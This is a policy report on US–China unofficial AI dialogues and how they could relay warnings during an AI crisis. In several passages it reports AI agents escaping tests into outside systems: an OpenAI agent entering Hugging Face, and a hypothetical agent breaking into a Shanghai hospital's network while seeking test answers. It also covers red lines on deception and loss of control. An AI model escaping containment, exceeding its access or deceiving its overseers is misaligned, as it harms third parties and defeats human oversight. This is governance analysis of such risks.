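# US–China track-two AI dialogues as channels in an AI crisis

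## What track-two dialogues are and what an AI crisis would ask of them

Track-two dialogues are unofficial meetings between people from rival or hostile countries who hold no government office, such as scientists, scholars and former officials. Participants can discuss what their governments should do, but they cannot commit a government to anything. Joseph Montville, an American diplomat, coined the term in the early 1980s. Americans and Soviets had already been meeting unofficially throughout the Cold War at gatherings such as the Pugwash conferences, and ideas from those meetings entered arms control agreements. Peter Jones, a scholar of the subject at the University of Ottawa, tells this history in Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015). He thinks calling the practice "diplomacy" may have been a mistake, because diplomats represent a state and these participants do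 not.

Chinese and American experts have held track-two meetings on artificial intelligence since 2019. Most of the work is slow, as participants compare definitions, try out ideas and learn how the other side thinks. In an emergency, however, they would need to carry a message within hours from someone who knows what has gone wrong to someone in the other country who can act on it.

In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) entered outside systems without permission while their developers were testing them. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that such an intrusion in either country would be a likely reason for one government to warn the other. In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up an official line for such warnings, the incident channel.

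### The three tracks and the value of deniability

Track one means talks between serving officials who speak for their governments. The first official US–China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, were track one.

Track 1.5 dialogues mix serving officials, who attend in a private capacity, with unofficial participants. *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, a guide from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), gives the China–US Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue as an example. Two American policy institutes ran it in succession from 2004 to 2019, bringing together active government and military officials, retired officials and think-tank experts.

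Track-two dialogues are talks in which no participant holds government office. The longest-running US–China example on AI and national security is the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which the Brookings Institution (a Washington think tank) and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run since October 2019.

In practice, track two is hard to distinguish from track 1.5. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, a study from a charity that has funded several of these dialogues, argues that many nominally unofficial meetings work like track 1.5, because participants on both sides brief their governments and the Chinese participants attend only with the Communist Party's permission. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes one such meeting, held at about the time of the Geneva talks. The American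 team met Pentagon officials beforehand and planned to meet them again afterwards. One former US official on the team assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect information on the Americans, but did not mind, because an intelligence report would get their points to Beijing faster. The tracks therefore differ less in what information reaches governments than in what participants have the authority to promise, since a retired general may be able to telephone a minister but have no power to commit the minister to anything.

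Deniability is a government's freedom to disown what unofficial participants said or agreed. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, said in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that governments keep "total deniability" over what comes out of such meetings. They value it because they can explore a position without adopting it. Jones cites the earliest contacts between influential Israelis and Palestinians, which took place in track-two meetings while Israeli law forbade citizens to meet members of the Palestine Liberation Organization. Officials can also test an idea through participants, one of Founders Pledge's interviewees explained, so that if the other side dislikes it, no government has proposed it or been rebuffed. A government can also disown an initiative it dislikes. George Shultz, US Secretary of State for most of the 1980s,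 recalled that he more than once had his staff tell a foreign government that Washington had nothing to do with a track-two effort.

In an emergency this freedom becomes a handicap. Someone who receives an urgent message through an unofficial contact will want to know whether the sender's government backs it, and that government cannot confirm it without giving up the deniability that made the contact attractive. Jones describes a related trade-off, which practitioners call the autonomy dilemma. Participants close to government can easily pass ideas to officials but tend to think as officials do, while independent participants think more freely but have trouble getting officials' attention. Independence is valuable for developing new policy but much less so for delivering a warning, since an official who does not know or trust the messenger may not listen.

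### What counts as an AI incident, and when it becomes a crisis

In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh, researchers at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and needs an urgent response. Their definition excludes slow problems, such as a model whose performance degrades over months. Other definitions also include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not.

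The September 2026 agreement left open what counts as an "incident", which affects how often anyone would have to make a call. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

An AI crisis is an actual or suspected AI incident that pressures the US and Chinese governments to decide within hours or days what happened and how to respond. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave VOA the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the AI system had escaped from an American laboratory and the hospital were in Shanghai, Chinese leaders would have to judge, perhaps the same day, whether the United States had attacked them, and American leaders would have to decide how much to admit. If the system and the hospital were in the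 same country, that country's regulators would handle the incident.

An AI crisis can start in four ways: an accident or loss of control, misuse by non-state actors, the theft or spread of a dangerous model, or an attack that one state suspects the other of making. The two governments' interest in reporting a crisis depends a good deal on how it started.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably oversee, correct or stop an AI system. A government whose own laboratory has had such a failure, or a more ordinary accident, has a strong reason to speak early, because if it stays silent, the other side may take the damage for a hostile act. It also has reasons to keep quiet, since admitting the failure would embarrass a national company and may reveal what its systems can do. Chinese officials have become more willing to treat loss of control as a real danger. In Geneva in 2024,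 the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic, four attendees told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). A year later, as Elmgren and Koh point out, China's National Emergency Response Plan placed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and President Xi Jinping has recently spoken of "technological loss of control".

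The two governments' interests are closest on misuse by non-state actors, such as a criminal group that uses a model to attack a power grid or a terrorist group that uses one to design a pathogen. Either country could be attacked this way without the other's government being behind it. Edelman names biological weapons and hacking by such groups as shared worries. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would discuss a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

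Theft is a more awkward case. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model and pass it on. Elmgren and Koh count theft by third parties among the shared risks worth reporting, because copies could spread across networks everywhere. But a rival would also learn from the warning that a valuable model had been stolen, and might look for a copy before looking for the thief. If the victim suspects the rival of the theft, it may not send a warning.

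When one state suspects the other of an attack, both lose most of their interest in reporting the incident. A government does not volunteer facts about its own operations, and a victim may want to hide how much it has found out. Elmgren and Koh would therefore leave clearly adversarial incidents, those that a government has attributed to a state, to other mechanisms.

An accident and an attack may look the same from outside. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited by The Straits Times, considered the case of AI agents reaching sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and found it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Track-two participants had already faced this problem in a role-play, described to DefenseScoop by a former US official, in which a weapon killed a pilot from the other country because an algorithm had gone wrong. They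 soon recognised that nobody would believe that explanation, given the tension between the United States and China. A rule that excludes only clear attacks at least leaves room to talk about unclear cases, where a message could do the most good.

### Five links between an incident and a decision

For a warning to be of any use, five things have to happen in order.

1. Someone knows of the incident. Engineers at a laboratory may know well before any official does. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules obliging the major AI companies to report serious incidents.
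2. That person is free to tell. Employers' confidentiality rules, secrecy laws and fear of punishment can all keep a well-informed person silent.
3. The message reaches a counterpart in the other country, which takes a working telephone number or address and someone willing to answer.
4. The counterpart believes it, although the sender's country may have every reason to lie.
5. The counterpart gets the message to a person who can act. Through unofficial contacts this step depends on a relay, someone who receives the message and passes it to a person with authority.

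A failure at any link stops the warning, so a channel can be unreliable even when each link is fairly reliable. If each of the five links worked 80% of the time, independently of the rest, about one warning in three would arrive (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The numbers are only an illustration, and real failures would tend to happen together, since a political quarrel can at once make people afraid to talk, slow to answer and less willing to believe what they hear.

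Official lines have to pass the same five points. A hotline helps mainly with reaching a counterpart, and the existing ones can be slow even at that. Elmgren and Koh note that the Defense Telephone Link between the two defence establishments needs 48 hours' notice for a call. They add that the existing lines do not provide the specialist knowledge needed to judge what an AI failure means. Track-two participants may have that knowledge, and some of them can reach a counterpart with a text message. It is much less certain that they would know of the incident or could speak about it.

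### What a message can do, and who has the authority to send it

"Warning" can mean notifying the other side that something has happened, explaining it, asking for technical help, reassuring the other side about intentions, or agreeing on restraint. The authority needed rises steeply from notifying to agreeing on restraint, as the Shanghai hospital example shows.

| Use of the message | In the hospital example | Who can send it |
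|---|---|---|
| Notify | An AI agent from an American laboratory has entered the hospital's network. | Anyone who knows and is free to tell; only a government can make it an official incident notification |
| Explain | The agent was looking for test answers and mistook the hospital's server for part of its exercise. | An engineer or scientist who understands the system |
| Ask for technical help | Please block these addresses and keep the server's logs. | A scientist can ask for advice; action needs the company or agency that runs the systems |
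| Reassure | No American agency ordered this, and no attack is under way. | An official who knows what the armed forces and intelligence services are doing |
| Agree on restraint | Neither side will retaliate while engineers trace the fault. | The leaders, or officials acting on their instructions |

Scientists are well suited to providing explanations, because an explanation's value depends on knowledge of the AI system and no government has to endorse it. Requests for help are more demanding than they look. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes incident reporting from incident response. Reporting typically runs one way, from a company to an authority after the event. In incident response, the affected parties communicate in both directions and work in real time to contain the damage. A request for help is part of incident response, so all five links have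 to hold for the reply as well, and within hours.

Scientists can seldom reassure another country about their own government's intentions, because they seldom know them. Unofficial dialogues can still convey a government's fears to officials who can respond, as an episode from 2020 suggests. Parts of the Chinese military apparently feared that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former US policymaker, who worked at the Pentagon at the time and whom Founders Pledge does not name, said that Chinese officials signaled this fear through track-two and track 1.5 dialogues, and that the signals reached the Pentagon's leaders. The reassurance then came from General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, who reportedly told his Chinese counterpart by telephone that he would call ahead of any attack. The evidence that the unofficial contacts mattered is the former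 policymaker's recollection alone.

Restraint is what unofficial participants are least able to offer. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi agreed in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. According to Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen two years later that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Both commitments came from heads of state, who command the forces concerned. A scientist who explains why an AI agent broke into a hospital may make it easier for leaders to hold back, but cannot promise that they will. An American who privately tried to negotiate restraint might also violate the Logan Act of 1799, which makes certain unauthorised negotiations with foreign governments a crime.

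## The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings at which senior AI scientists from China and the West write and sign joint statements on the dangers of advanced AI. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first meeting in October 2023. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Yao, of Tsinghua University, have won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing. Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.

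Scientists of this rank are more likely to be able to explain an AI failure than to hear of it in time and get the news to officials. Much of the evidence comes from who signed the statements and whom the scientists met, because the statements themselves mostly concern what governments and developers should do.

### Organiser, money and method

The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, organises the meetings. Its founders, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, had helped develop the first dialogue alongside FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. The Forum began as a project under FAR.AI and started to separate from it in the second half of 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. It takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to IDAIS. American philanthropy pays for at least part of the work. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses*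 records two recommended grants totalling $1,167,513, and Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $450,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and 2026.

The IDAIS website describes the participants as leading scientists and gives no procedure for choosing them. The lists of signatories suggest that the organisers start with the founders' colleagues and add people to suit the host and the topic. For example, leaders of the Beijing Academy of AI and the president of the Berggruen Institute each signed when their own institution hosted. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *International AI safety dialogues* advised organisers of such events to keep them non-partisan to avoid alienating participants or outsiders.

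A typical meeting lasts two or three days. In Venice in 2024, the scientists spent the first day discussing warning thresholds, national AI safety institutes, verification and international governance, and based their statement on those discussions. Policymakers joined on the second day, when the scientists presented the statement and discussed with them how to get its proposals adopted. In London in 2026, the participants drafted and signed their text within three days, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

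Published versions of the Venice statement differ on how much funding AI safety research should receive. The version in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* calls for new safety research funds to reach a third of AI research and development spending, while the archived version calls only for "a significant fraction".

### Oxford and Beijing: registration and red lines

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Nineteen people, four of whom held posts in China, signed a statement, which Russell's research centre, CHAI, published in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They recommended that governments track AI incidents, set red lines, and require developers to register models above a certain level of capability. If a system crossed a red line, its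 operators would have to shut it down immediately, "including all copies".

The demand about copies matters in a crisis because if a runaway system had copied itself to computers in both the United States and China, neither government could delete every copy alone. The signatories asked governments to cooperate in maintaining the ability to carry out a shutdown, but did not describe how one government would ask another to begin one.

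Five months later in Beijing, the group set out what the red lines should be. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, counted 24 signatories. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, signed for the first time, as did Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua. The chief executive of the Chinese model developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, also signed.

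The five red lines come from IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The right-hand column below adds a question that two people discussing a real incident would still have to settle.

| Red line | What the signatories would rule out | What a caller would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | Does a developer's general go-ahead count as approval? |
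| Power seeking | A system that acts to increase its power and influence unduly | What is "unduly"? |
| Assisting weapon development | A system that substantially increases people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | How much help is substantial? |
| Cyberattacks | A system that can carry out cyberattacks on its own, causing serious financial losses or equivalent harm | How large a loss, and did a person choose the target? |
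| Deception | A system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing the other lines | How would anyone notice? |

Most of the lines concern what a system can do, so a laboratory could find in a test that its model had crossed one even though it had done no damage and there was no AI incident to report. A harmful accident might also cross none of them. If an engineer told a Chinese colleague that the American AI agent in the Shanghai hospital's network had carried out an autonomous cyberattack, the engineer would be using a category whose definition both had seen, which would save time. But they could not tell from the definition whether the hospital's losses were serious enough to count, or what either government should do next.

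The line on deception relates to the first step in the chain, in which someone must learn of the incident. If a model could mislead its own designers about its abilities, the laboratory might not know it had anything to report.

The signatories' plan for enforcing the lines relied on domestic registration, common international standards and access to markets. They also wanted a stronger technical network between countries, built through visiting researcher programmes, conferences and workshops. Such a network would help people get to know each other, but the plan contained no procedure for an emergency.

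### Venice: a plan for national authorities

The third meeting, in September 2024, produced the most detailed proposals for emergencies. Thirty-two people signed. The newcomers included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; Sam Bowman, a researcher at the American AI company Anthropic; and Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI. A senior executive of Singapore's media and communications regulator also signed, so the meeting was not strictly track two.

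IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes that each state create authorities that can "detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks" within its own territory. These authorities should then draw up a global contingency plan for severe incidents. An international body would bring the authorities together and ensure that every state adopted a minimum set of measures, including model registration, disclosure and tripwires, which are danger signs chosen in advance to trigger a response. The statement also proposes early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line.

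Much of this addresses the five links that a warning has to pass through. Registration and incident reporting would help an authority learn what had happened inside a laboratory. The signatories suggested that engineers have a personal duty to protect the public, as doctors and lawyers do, which could make it easier for an employee to speak. Authorities that already met through an international body would know their counterparts, and a contingency plan could specify whom each of them should alert at home. The signatories also proposed research on ways to verify what developers, and eventually other states, claim about their systems, which could make a warning easier to believe.

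These proposals for institutions, however, leave out details that would matter in the first hours of a crisis. The signatories did not say which incidents an authority should report abroad, how soon, or to whom. They wanted experts to work with the authorities to establish incident reporting and contingency plans, but did not give them a role in passing on warnings. Futurism found the statement detailed on remedies but relatively vague about what the risks were and how they might come about. That vagueness would be a problem for a duty officer, who needs to know what to look for.

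Part of the Venice idea has since reappeared in Chinese policy writing. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, proposed that relevant agencies in the two countries begin by naming emergency contact points for AI. Xiao Qian is deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that helps to run the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. Naming contact points would be a much smaller step than creating an international body, and the two governments could do this without waiting for other countries.

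### Shanghai and London: deception, then misuse

The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 dealt with AI systems that deceive their makers. The signatories wrote that some systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". According to the organisers' summary, they called for safety evaluations and monitoring before and after a model's release, red lines that outsiders can verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start.

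Thirty-two people signed again. Two newcomers came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute that belongs to CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Dan Hendrycks, an American safety researcher who advises Elon Musk's company xAI, also joined. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories.

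In April 2026 the scientists met at the Royal Society in London and shifted their focus from AI systems that escape control to people who misuse AI. All four founders signed the resulting statement. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), an article from Tsinghua AIR, the institute Zhang founded, contains the text in English and Chinese. The statement mainly recommends that states recognise AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat and commit to preventing them. The signatories gave the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination. The Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements had named neither country.

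The London signatories warned that, on current trends, non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They mentioned attacks that shut down hospitals, water systems, electricity grids, financial markets or air traffic control, and they thought some damage was already likely because preparation had lagged.

The forecast runs until the spring of 2027 and will be hard to score, because "certain" capabilities could mean a few or many. The best-known AI intrusion of 2026 does not settle the forecast. In Xiao's account, an OpenAI agent escaped during a test into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI is one of the world's best-funded laboratories, so the incident is weak evidence of what a small criminal group can do.

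The signatories wanted governments and industry to share threat indicators across borders to help defend against cyberattacks. These indicators are technical traces that help defenders recognise an attack, such as the addresses it comes from or the software it leaves behind. The signatories called arrangements between the leading AI jurisdictions "essential" and said they would welcome coordination between developers and bodies such as Interpol.

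Routinely sharing these indicators would help in a crisis because staff on both sides would already have contacts and a common format for technical facts. It would also be easier to agree on than a duty to disclose accidents, since the information concerns criminals both governments want to stop. But the signatories did not say which agencies should exchange the indicators or how quickly.

The English and Chinese versions also define non-state actors differently, which shows how much care a shared vocabulary needs. In the English text, they include individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and ability to misuse AI. The Chinese text defines them as actors without government authorisation. If a criminal gang attacked a power grid on behalf of an intelligence service, the English definition would appear to cover the gang and the Chinese one would appear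 to exclude it. In a crisis, the two sides would be arguing about whether a government was behind the gang.

The figures near the end do not match either. The English text has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the Chinese text has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The recommendations do not depend on these numbers, but the scientists had days to prepare the text, and people translating an urgent message would have much less time.

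### What a crisis could draw on

No IDAIS statement appears to set up a way for the signatories to contact each other. The Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London texts contain no contact list, no agreed way to send an urgent message and no promise to answer one, and the organisers' summary of the Shanghai statement includes none of these either. The recommendations are for governments, developers, funders and the research community. Participants may well have each other's private numbers simply because they have met.

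The meetings have probably been most useful in letting participants get to know each other. Fifty-eight people signed at least one of the first four statements. Seven signed all four: the founders, Heide, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, and Gillian Hadfield, a Canadian legal scholar. Hinton, Fu and Xue have signed three. These people have negotiated texts together and probably have some idea of how the others argue and when they exaggerate, which would help one of them judge a surprising message from another.

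However, the group has few members at the companies where an incident is most likely to begin. Nobody on the first four lists gave OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek or Alibaba as an employer. If a model escaped from one of those companies, the signatories might learn of it from a friend or from the news. Bowman could hear sooner about trouble at Anthropic, and the Zhipu signatories about trouble at their own firm, but they might not be free to tell anyone.

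The Hugging Face incident suggests where acquaintance could help. According to Xiao, an open model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) helped to contain the OpenAI agent. The defenders didn't need an introduction to use the model, because anyone can download it. If they had needed to ask the company a question, they might have reached it through one of several Western scientists who had already signed statements alongside Zhang Peng, its chief executive, or Tang Jie.

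A caller could also use shared vocabulary and agreed danger signs. The red lines give Chinese and Western scientists common names for several kinds of failure, and the early-warning thresholds would let them discuss a model that is approaching one of those failures. The statements published so far give no scores or test procedures, so two laboratories could test the same model and disagree about whether it had reached a threshold.

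The Safe AI Forum comes closest to a secretariat that can reach all the participants. It has convened five meetings, and Heide led a delegation to Yao's college at Tsinghua in March 2026, so its staff presumably hold current contact details on both sides. MATS's *Safe AI Forum* describes the Forum's research programme, which invites trainee researchers to work on incident categories, communication channels, joint investigations and crisis-management protocols.

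Organising conferences is different from handling urgent calls in a crisis, however. The five meetings took up roughly two weeks in two and a half years, so a crisis would almost certainly start between them. The Forum has not announced a duty officer or an out-of-hours number. A Chinese scientist who received an urgent call from it would be dealing with an American non-profit that has no official standing in either country.

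### Agreement among people who already agree

Sceptics can object that IDAIS brings together people who were already worried about AI, so their agreement shows little about what their governments or companies would accept. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who attended the Beijing meeting, told Silicon UK that he had found "remarkable agreement" on AI safety and the red lines. A sceptic would expect this, since someone who thought the dangers imaginary would have little reason to spend days drafting a warning about them. Gleave, Tang and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, all IDAIS signatories, are also among the first signatories of a similar appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, according to its *Individual Signatories* list.

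Signing a statement also does not bind the signatory's employer. Zhang Peng signed the Beijing red lines, but that did not oblige his company to stop training a model that crossed one. Similarly, Bowman's signature did not commit Anthropic to the Venice plan. Xiao calls the wider problem an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies, universities and specialist groups have the knowledge but governments have the power to act.

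The organisers describe their purpose as building a shared understanding of the risks, informing talks between governments and preparing the ground for cooperation. They do not claim to represent governments, but they take the statements to officials directly. Gardels, who edits the magazine of the institute that co-hosted the Venice meeting, compares IDAIS to the Pugwash conferences and argues that only "disinterested" scientists who know the technology from the inside can counterbalance the people profiting from it. "Disinterested" describes Hinton better than it does the executives who signed in Beijing. But executives are useful to a crisis channel because they are involved, and a group made up only of retired professors would be slower to learn that a system had failed.

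Prior agreement among the scientists is less of a defect when delivering a warning than when making policy. Two scientists who both take loss of control seriously can discuss the logs without first arguing about whether it is possible. It is harder for one of them to persuade an official who does not share that view, so the scientists' access to officials matters more than their unanimity.

The scientists do have access to officials, at least in China. The organisers report that they met senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, and that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines. Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, which summarises a Financial Times report, treats the officials' presence at the Beijing meeting as a sign of tacit endorsement. During the Shanghai meeting, the city's Communist Party secretary, Chen Jining,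 received Hinton and other experts. However, Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) presents this reception as part of the World AI Conference, so it is evidence of Hinton's standing more than of official interest in the statement.

Evidence that the statements changed policy is much weaker. Chinese leaders have since made similar statements. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects examples, including a call for humans to remain able to "press the stop button at critical moments", which is close to what the Oxford signatories wanted. Xi Jinping made his first known public reference to the loss of control of AI in July 2026, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, which also cautions that China's leaders may not mean the same thing by it as safety researchers do. A month after the London meeting, Bessent announced talks on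 non-state actors. Officials could have reached any of these positions through their own advisers or in response to the year's incidents, so similar wording doesn't show that the dialogues influenced them. Xiao does credit IDAIS and other unofficial dialogues with already discussing many of the technical issues around misuse by non-state actors, and she considers the remaining obstacles more political than technical.

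The organisers' accounts are less informative about Washington. The organisers mention senior Chinese officials at two meetings and serving American officials at none, although they do not name most of the policymakers who came to Venice. Britain and China have each hosted twice, Italy once, and the United States never. There are good reasons to meet elsewhere. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet directly and need venues in third countries where taking part will not endanger their future travel. But an American scientist who received a warning from a Chinese colleague through IDAIS would probably have to find a separate way to get it to the White House or the Pentagon.

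## Dialogues among former officials, security experts and companies

Most other US–China dialogues on AI bring together former officials, military specialists and policy scholars. These participants are less likely than a laboratory scientist to understand why an AI system has failed, but more likely to know somebody in government who would take their call. Colin Kahl, for example, was the Pentagon's under secretary for policy in the Biden administration. By January 2025 he had led the American delegation to the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue for about two years.

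### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Several participants recounted the history of this dialogue at a public event, transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped start it while at Brookings, said that in about 2018 he and his colleagues were worried about talk of an AI arms race. They feared that if each country built up its military AI without knowing what the other intended, the two might end up in a war that neither wanted. Meserole hoped that norms for AI could begin between two countries and then spread to others, as norms against the spread of nuclear weapons had.

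The Chinese side had similar worries. In July 2019, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held a session on AI at an international forum. Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, recalled that Brookings then proposed a bilateral dialogue to Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who later signed three IDAIS statements. Fu and John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, launched the dialogue that October.

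Funding came from the Berggruen Institute, which also co-hosted the IDAIS meeting in Venice, and from the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest's Minderoo Foundation, according to the Brookings Institution's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The two teams met in third countries when they could and online during the pandemic. They held two rounds a year even when relations between their governments were at their worst, and had completed 11 by January 2025.

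The early rounds dealt mainly with autonomous weapons, but the later ones have moved closer to the kind of AI crisis in which a warning would matter. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, nearly 40 people compared their understanding of more than 20 terms, including "catastrophic risks" and "existential risks" (CISS, *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, 2025). In Dubai that November, participants discussed what "loss of control" means and worked through scenarios about non-state actors and AI systems that behave inconsistently (CISS, *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*, 2025). More than 40 people attended the fourteenth round, in Munich in February 2026, where the main topics included loss of control and misuse by non-state actors (CISS, 2026). The two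 institutions met again between rounds in Geneva on 17 June 2026 (CISS, 2026).

The participants' knowledge of AI has probably improved too. A commentary on the website China-US Focus criticized track-two dialogues on AI for drawing most of their participants from foreign policy and the military, with few technical experts or industry representatives. At the twelfth round, however, Michael Sellitto, who ran geopolitics and security policy at Anthropic, and Tucker Hamilton, a former head of AI testing for the US Air Force, each chaired a session. Meserole now runs the Frontier Model Forum, the association of AI developers. If he still has his Chinese colleagues' phone numbers, he could put a worried engineer at a member company in touch with a security expert in Beijing by making two calls. Nobody appears to have given him that task, and the company's lawyers might object to the contact.

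Both teams have regular contact with their governments. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, write that the two think tanks invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. Edelman, the former US official who takes part, told Brookings that a track-two dialogue can never claim more access than an official one and can only hope to contribute better ideas.

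### Memos, scenarios and paired papers

The teams published nothing for the first few years. Meserole thought this privacy, along with dinners and conversations outside the sessions, helped people speak freely. He added that having already met in person allowed them to keep working together when the pandemic forced them online.

Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos explaining how it understood a topic and sent them to the other. Meserole most valued the memos on how AI systems fail. Supporters of rapid deployment in either country could argue that the other side did not understand the dangers and would rush ahead regardless, so caution would only mean falling behind. That argument was harder to make once each team had read the other's memos on these failures.

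Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote many of the scenarios. The first were short hypothetical cases, meant to get people away from prepared positions. Later the organisers put Americans and Chinese on the same team and had them work out how an AI mistake might escalate a conventional war. Schneider worded her text so that nobody could tell which country's system had failed. The two sides also took turns proposing scenarios, and she found their choices informative because each side tended to write about what it feared most.

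Hiding the country's identity makes the discussion easier but also less like a real crisis. In the Shanghai hospital example, everyone would soon know that the agent had come from an American laboratory, and each participant would have a government to defend. The exercises give people practice in discussing an AI accident with the other side, but no one has tested whether they would talk as freely about a real one.

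The dialogue's members also publish papers in which Americans and Chinese respond to each other. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases. First, a system fails technically or a government decides to use it dangerously. The system then acts, its action has effects such as deaths or damaged infrastructure, and the harmed state responds. If that state also responds with AI-enabled weapons, those could fail too.

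In his reply, Kahl suggests standard communication procedures for cases in which a military AI system does something unintended, and agreed checks on voice and text messages so that neither side mistakes a synthetic message for a real one. He would start with modest steps that carry little risk for either country, since he expects any agreement about software to be hard to verify. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, proposes that crisis channels include technical means of telling a malfunction from an attack. He puts more weight than Kahl on politics, and argues that technical agreements will remain fragile without trust and, eventually, international law. Both see a need for better communication, and they differ mainly on how much it can do while relations are poor.

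### The glossary and the dispute over two words

In the early rounds, participants found they were using the same words to mean different things, so they set up a terminology group. Xiao and Zhu report that the group reached "consensus on 25 terms". The five recognised nuclear powers had set an encouraging precedent in 2022, when they published a joint glossary of nuclear terms after ten years of difficult talks.

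"Consensus" probably meant something looser than 25 shared definitions. At the ninth round, in February 2024, the teams discussed the first six terms, among them "lethality" and "autonomous weapons systems". They set out to compare the definitions their governments' agencies had already published, not to merge them. The Brookings Institution calls the results "parallel glossaries". In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese team counts three terminology reports from each side. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) noted that the two sides had still not finalised an agreed glossary.

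Listing the two countries' definitions side by side can still be useful in an emergency. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the terminology group in 2023, said that its members discussed "meaningful human control" to find out how each country's technical traditions and views of security shaped its understanding of the phrase. Someone who knows where the definitions differ can ask a caller the right question, but the person who answers an urgent call may never have seen either list.

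The group could not agree on how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence. A system can have one without much of the other. A landmine explodes without anyone deciding to set it off but is not intelligent, while a capable chatbot that only answers questions has little autonomy. Xiao and Zhu thought the dispute showed how complex the technology is and how hard it would be to apply arms control to it. They suggested classifying weapons by rating their autonomy and intelligence separately.

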